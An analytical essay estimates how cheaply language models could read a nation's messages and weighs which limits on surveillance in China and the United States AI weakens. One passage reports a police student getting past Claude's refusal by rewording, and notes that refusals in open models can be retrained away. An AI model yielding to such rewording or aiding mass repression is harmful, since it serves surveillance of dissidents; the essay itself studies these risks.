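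The table uses the off-peak prices that DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed in September 2026 for V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model. A million tokens cost $0.22 for new input, $0.007 for input the system has recently processed and stored, and $0.66 for output.

| What the model processes each day | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 45 billion messages, 20 tokens each | 900 billion | $198,000 |
| The same 1,000 tokens of instructions for each user | 1.1 trillion | $7,700 |
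| A 50-token report on each user | 55 billion | $36,300 |
| Total | | $242,000 |

That is about $88 million a year, or eight cents per user. If people did the job instead, each reading 500 characters a minute for eight hours a day, it would take 3.75 million readers. At the pay Chinese companies offered censors in 2025, they would cost between $19 billion and $38 billion a year.

The real bill could be higher, because the message count is old and some messages are presumably pictures or voice notes, which cost more to process. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each user, the total would rise to about $350 million a year. The bill could also be lower. One marketplace was selling V4 Flash input tokens for $0.045 per million on 4 December, about a fifth of the official price, though it had charged $0.13 the day before, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input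 price by 65.4%* (2026).

Costs are also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $88 million would fall to under $7 million in one year and about $500,000 in two. But the estimate measures the cost of a fixed quality of work, not the price of a token. The decline also slows to about 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old. Reading chat messages is not a new ability, so the slower rate, which would give about $19 million after a year, may be a better guide.

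Reading the messages of 340 million Americans would cost about $27 million a year at eight cents per person, slightly less than ICE's ImmigrationOS contract with Palantir. The protections for Americans' messages are therefore legal and technical rather than financial. The police generally need a warrant to read them, and many apps encrypt them.

AI has nearly removed the labour of reading what surveillance collects, but it has done much less to reduce the labour of acting on it. Chinese police departments that bought face recognition hired only slightly fewer officers afterwards. Some actions take little labour, such as sending a threatening message or turning a health code red. For other actions, automated reading could increase the demand for officers by producing many more names than they can visit.

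### Records that do not match

Tencent, which runs WeChat, already knows which account sent each message. Government records are messier. Many Chinese blacklist records never reached the central databases, and the American tax service could verify very few of the addresses that ICE requested.

Language models can clean up and match such records, which makes both old and new data more useful. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, says AI has changed Chinese surveillance mainly by shifting it from accumulating information to processing it automatically in real time. The same kind of processing could let officials search records they collected years ago and never looked at.

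But a model can't supply a fact that nobody recorded. If a blacklist gives only the name Zhang Wei and the city of Ningbo, thousands of people may match, and a model that picks the most likely one will often be wrong. A model also can't make rival departments share their files. A determined leader can order them to, as President Trump has done, and AI then makes the order much easier to carry out. AI therefore weakens this limit but doesn't remove it.

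### Errors

In Xinjiang, the authorities detained most of the people a police platform flagged in one week. SAVE, the American system for checking citizenship, flagged some voters who had already proved they were citizens.

Suppose a country has one billion adults, and one in 10,000 of them, or 100,000 people, is organising opposition. A detector catches 99% of the organisers. The table shows the results if it also wrongly flags 1% or 0.01% of everyone else.

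| | 1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Other people flagged | About 10 million | About 100,000 |
| Share of flagged people who are organisers | About 1% | About 50% |
| Organisers missed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Time for 100,000 officers to visit everyone flagged, at two visits a day each | About 50 days | 1 day |

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, use similar figures to argue that a state can't reliably pick out rare opponents from a whole population. They think better AI won't help, because "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". This is true for any fixed error rate, but better AI can lower the error rate, and a hundredfold cut would turn an unmanageable list of suspects into one the police could check in a day. Their claim that a trade-off will always remain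 is more convincing. Officials who set any detector to flag fewer innocent people will miss more organisers.

A state could try to cut its error rate from 1% to 0.01% by giving everyone it flags a second test with the same error rate, since 1% of 1% is 0.01%. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two language models reading the same messages would probably make related ones, because if one misreads a joke, the other may well misread it too. Phone locations or bank records would make a better second test. Officials would also struggle to find out whether they had reached 0.01%, since innocent people and organisers will both deny organising anything.

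People also adapt once they know what the police look for. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention coded language, masks and leaving phones at home. A language model can often work out what coded language means, but it has no data on people who meet without their phones.

False positives don't stop a government that accepts mass detention. It wants to detain the organisers, and even the worse detector finds 99% of them. It can also lock up the ten million innocent people who are wrongly flagged, or warn most of them and detain the rest. China's two main watch lists may already hold about that many people, so managing such a list would be nothing new. Mass detention requires guards and camps, and it takes people away from their work. It can also weaken obedience, because people who see the innocent punished learn that behaving well won't keep them safe. Xinjiang shows that a government may accept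 these drawbacks, at least in one region.

In the United States, people the government wrongly flags can sometimes sue, and voters can punish the officials responsible. Errors therefore limit the American government more than the Chinese one, and more accurate AI would remove one of the better arguments against using surveillance systems.

### Officials who distort or ignore the system

People who run surveillance systems sometimes use them for their own ends. Officials in the Chinese city known as Meritown recorded only what suited them, and a US border agency employee used location data to track co-workers. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this problem is worse in a dictatorship, where local officials hide incidents if their superiors demand stability and exaggerate threats if their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems add to the distortion by overstating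 how reliable the systems are.

Some scholars expect AI to help rulers with this. Feldstein's *Artificial intelligence and digital repression* lists solving loyalty problems among a ruler's agents as one of three advantages AI offers autocrats. A discussion in Truex's *Will AI create permanent dictatorships* makes a similar point about human watchers, whose incentives may differ from the government's. For example, software could check a grid attendant's patrol reports against the attendant's phone location and detect patrols that never happened.

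But the attendant can also use a language model to write a month of plausible reports in a minute. And checking junior staff doesn't restrain the people who control the system. In Zhengzhou, the officials who misused the health codes had the authority to have it done. Beijing has tried to supervise the software itself. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required large platforms to register details of algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to update the filing when the system changes. But this rule covers companies' recommendation systems, and a local police chief has many other ways to mislead Beijing.

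### Law and courts

Chinese courts can't overrule the party. American courts have blocked ICE's access to tax records, but the Supreme Court has let SAVE keep running for now.

AI lets officials do more before a court can rule, though it doesn't change what the court may order. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, gives several examples from democracies. British police used live facial recognition at protests, and courts reviewed it months later. The Dutch parliament learned about a secret system for rating welfare claimants only after leaks. American airport security also gave travellers secret risk scores. People can't challenge a score they don't know about, and when they do find out, the model may be too complicated for a judge to tell why it gave that score.

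A law that protects medical records does little good if an agency can buy records of someone's journeys and purchases and use a model to infer that they are having cancer treatment.

For courts to limit surveillance, the government must also obey them. The Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he protested alone in 2019, and he took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled in 2023 that using face recognition in this way, without strict safeguards, violated his right to privacy. Russia had already stopped recognising the court's authority, though a ruling like this can still bind other countries. AI doesn't make it easier or harder for a government to ignore judges once it has decided to.

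### Unwilling suppliers

Chinese internet companies must censor by law, and some profit from police work. American companies have more freedom to refuse, but Amazon's doorbell camera business, Ring, partnered with more than 1,300 American police departments before it paused its portal for police requests in 2024. Anthropic was labelled a supply-chain risk for trying to restrict military use of its model.

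For language models, open release has largely removed this limit. V4 Flash is an open model, so DeepSeek cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded. Some users Anthropic banned have already switched to open models. Open models may be several months behind the best closed ones, but reading chat messages doesn't require the best model.

Chip suppliers still have some power, because a government needs a lot of computing to watch a whole country. The Insider argues that China is the only non-democratic country with everything it needs to build such a system by itself, partly because Huawei makes its own AI chips. Smaller dictatorships have to buy from foreign suppliers, so export controls could slow them down, unless China is willing to sell to them.

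### Rulers misled by their own information

People who fear arrest hide their opinions, so the more a dictator represses them, the less he knows about how unhappy they are. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Ronald Wintrobe. The protests of November 2022 took China's leaders by surprise. American leaders also get bad advice, but reporters can publish what officials would rather hide, as they did with the manual for ICE's targeting tool.

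One view is that AI solves the dictator's problem because rulers no longer have to rely on what people tell officials. Someone who praises the mayor in a survey may complain in a private chat and search for jobs abroad. Software that combines millions of such clues could show the ruler which policies people hate, and he could then change those policies or arrest the angriest critics.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) instead expect AI to reinforce an autocratic government's ideology and fantasies, at the expense of a better understanding of the world. Suppose censors delete complaints about a new dam. A model trained on the remaining posts overestimates support for dams, so officials build more and delete the new complaints as well. Democracies have biased AI too, but the bias is harder to correct when leaders can't see it and nobody dares to point it out.

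The two sides disagree mainly about whether people's real opinions still appear somewhere in the data. If people complain in private messages, a state that can read those messages will find out, but if they stop complaining even there, more computing won't reveal what they think.

The political scientist Eddie Yang has since tested part of this. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang argues that repression changes how citizens behave, which leaves less useful information in AI's training data and makes the AI worse at repression. Farrell welcomed the paper in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). Yang had reached a very similar argument independently and, unlike the 2022 essay, had tested specific hypotheses against quantitative data. Yang was still defending the argument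 in 2025 in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

However, Yang and a co-author point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can improve the AI that dictatorships use for repression. Large language models take this much further, because their developers train them on text from around the world. Such a model can recognise a complaint about a corrupt mayor even if Chinese censors have deleted every Chinese example. The Chinese officials who used Claude to report on public sentiment were using a model from outside their own censorship system, although they may have chosen it simply for its quality.

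Officials can still introduce distortions themselves. Anthropic found one operation that was using Claude to rewrite foreign news in official language. A model can do this well, and a leader who reads only the rewritten version will be no better informed than before.

The Chinese government's failure to foresee the protests of 2022 is weaker evidence for either side than it looks. China's leaders may well have known that people were angry about lockdowns. But to foresee the protests, they needed to know that a fire in Urumqi would bring crowds onto the streets in Shanghai, and the protesters themselves couldn't have known that a week earlier. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the economist Timur Kuran's idea of preference falsification, in which people pretend to be loyal and hide their grievances. How such people will act in a crisis depends on what they see others doing, so reading their messages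 beforehand is of limited use in predicting it.

AI could also help dictators by giving them better advice. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine* presents a model in which repression raises the stakes for a ruler who might lose power, so he chooses advisers for loyalty over competence and makes worse decisions. An AI adviser might be both loyal and competent, but the ruler would still have to listen to it.

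The dilemma also affects the opposition. Gehlbach and colleagues note that in a very repressive country, opponents are unsure how popular the dictator is. If the dictator alone could find this out through AI, he would gain an advantage over them as well as better information.

The later evidence supports a narrower claim than the one about spirals of delusion. Repression does seem to damage the data a government gets from its own people, but nobody has shown that AI has led a ruler into a disastrous mistake. Language models greatly weaken the limit that unreliable data places on surveillance, but probably only for rulers who want to know the truth.

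### Enforcers who may refuse

Chinese leaders can't be sure that soldiers would fire on a crowd again as they did in 1989. American officials have sometimes left their posts rather than carry out an order, as two did under President Nixon.

Iran is a more recent test. After the protests that began in 2022, its government installed AI cameras to detect women who weren't covering their hair, but many women kept defying the rule. In January 2026, millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the regime survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. Despite its cameras, the regime still needed people who were willing to shoot protesters, including foreign militias, who were presumably less reluctant to fire on Iranians.

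AI could weaken this limit well before anyone builds a robot army, because fewer people would have to agree to an order. Suppose each person involved in an illegal mass arrest has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If the operation needs 500 people, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will. If software reduces the number needed to 50, the chance falls to about 40%. One person can make the operation public by leaking it, although a single refusal rarely stops it. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but soldiers may refuse because their friends do.

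Armed robots could remove the limit altogether, though they would also expose the ruler to an AI-enabled coup.

### Rules on buying and joining data

In the United States, requiring agencies to get a warrant before they buy people's data would restore a limit that AI is removing. When analysts had to follow phones one at a time, an agency could use only a fraction of the location data it bought, but an AI model could go through all of it. To get a warrant, officers normally have to explain to a judge what they are looking for and why, which is hard to do for a search of everybody. Agencies could respond by having AI draft far more applications, and an overworked judge might approve them too quickly. The rule also wouldn't cover records that the government already holds.

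AI makes it harder to write limits on joining files. The American rules from 1988 cover agencies that match records by computer. An AI agent could look up a person in a tax file, then in a health file, and write a paragraph about them without ever creating a combined database. Rules written for matching whole files may not cover this. A rule about what an officer may ask for, like the one in tax law, would work better.

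In China, either kind of rule would work only as far as the party chose to restrain itself. It restrained itself somewhat when it limited the blacklists in 2020, but it has shown no sign of restraining its political police.

### Privacy technology

Barez and colleagues want AI researchers to work on tools that make surveillance less effective. One is differential privacy, which adds a little random noise to results so that no individual's record changes them much. A health ministry might report 212 cases of a disease in a district when the real number is 209. Researchers can still study the disease, but nobody can work out from the total whether a particular resident has it. This protects people whose data goes into statistics or into training a model, but not from an officer who is allowed to look up their names in the original file.

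Encryption is more useful against mass reading. The estimate of eight cents per user assumes the government can get the text. With end-to-end encryption, messages are readable only on the sender's and recipient's phones, so the state has to break into individual phones or make the app scan messages before sending them. Both are possible, but breaking into a billion phones would cost far more than $88 million. Governments know that encryption is an obstacle. Barez and colleagues describe a leaked 2024 European Union document whose recommendations, in their view, amounted to creating back doors in encryption software.

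They also want tools people can use themselves, such as software that scrambles faces in photographs. Hong Kong protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. These methods can work for a while but may fail as soon as the police update their software, and platforms can ban the tools. None of them helps much when the government can make people install a camera or a phone app.

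### AI that refuses, and AI that helps the public

If AI takes over work that people might refuse to do, developers could train it to refuse unlawful orders too. At present this is a weak defence. The Chinese police student who asked Claude to choose targets got past its refusal by rewording the request. When a human officer refuses, everyone involved knows about it and the officer may testify later, whereas a user can just ask a model again. If the model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 63% chance that it will comply at least once in 100 attempts.

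Developers can make refusals more reliable, and companies can watch for users who keep rewording the same request. But a government with its own copy of an open model can remove the refusals by retraining it. Refusals also depend on which law the AI follows. In China, much political repression is legal, so an AI that refused only unlawful orders would still carry out much of it. Refusals are most promising in a democracy that builds them into military and police systems before a leader tries to misuse those systems, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that governments won't welcome them.

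AI can also help people watch the government. Researchers in Washington reviewed about 346,000 Chinese procurement records to study ethnic surveillance. If each record were 2,000 tokens long, DeepSeek's V4 Flash could read them all for about $150 at the official price. A local newspaper could afford that. It could also use a model to search police contracts for purchases of location data. Someone SAVE has wrongly flagged could use a model to work out which documents to send.

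Anastasopoulos and Lian recommend publicising the failures of surveillance systems, because fear of an all-seeing state makes people obey even when nobody is watching them. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people defer less to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. This fits the evidence from China that compliance with surveillance fades with experience. But the advice is risky for people the police are actually watching, because a campaign that persuaded dissidents the cameras didn't work could get some of them arrested.

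Such help is much more useful in the United States than in China. American reporters can publish what they find with a model, and a court may act on it. The Chinese government can stop publishing procurement records, block foreign models and imprison reporters.

### The two countries compared

| Limit | China | United States | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Millions of informants, as well as human censors | Staff run the searches and make the arrests | Nearly removes it for reading, but weakens it only slightly for physical enforcement |
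| Records that do not match | Many authorities with incompatible records | Outdated citizenship data and missing addresses | Weakens it, but can't supply missing facts |
| Errors | The state tolerates large numbers of false positives | People wrongly flagged can sometimes sue | Weakens it if false positives fall, though mass detention makes accuracy less important |
| Officials who distort or ignore the system | Selective reports and misused health codes | Staff break the rules on using data | Weakens it for junior staff and leaves it for those in charge |
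| Law and courts | Courts can't overrule the party | Courts block some programmes, often late | Leaves courts' powers alone, but lets officials act before a ruling |
| Unwilling suppliers | Companies must cooperate, and some profit | Companies can refuse, at a cost | Open models largely remove it for language models, while chips remain a limit for smaller states |
| Rulers misled by their own information | Censorship and fear hide discontent | The press and elections expose some mistakes | Weakens it for rulers who want the truth |
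| Enforcers who may refuse | Leaders can't be sure that troops will obey | Officials have left their posts rather than obey | Weakens it by reducing the number of people needed, and armed robots could remove it |
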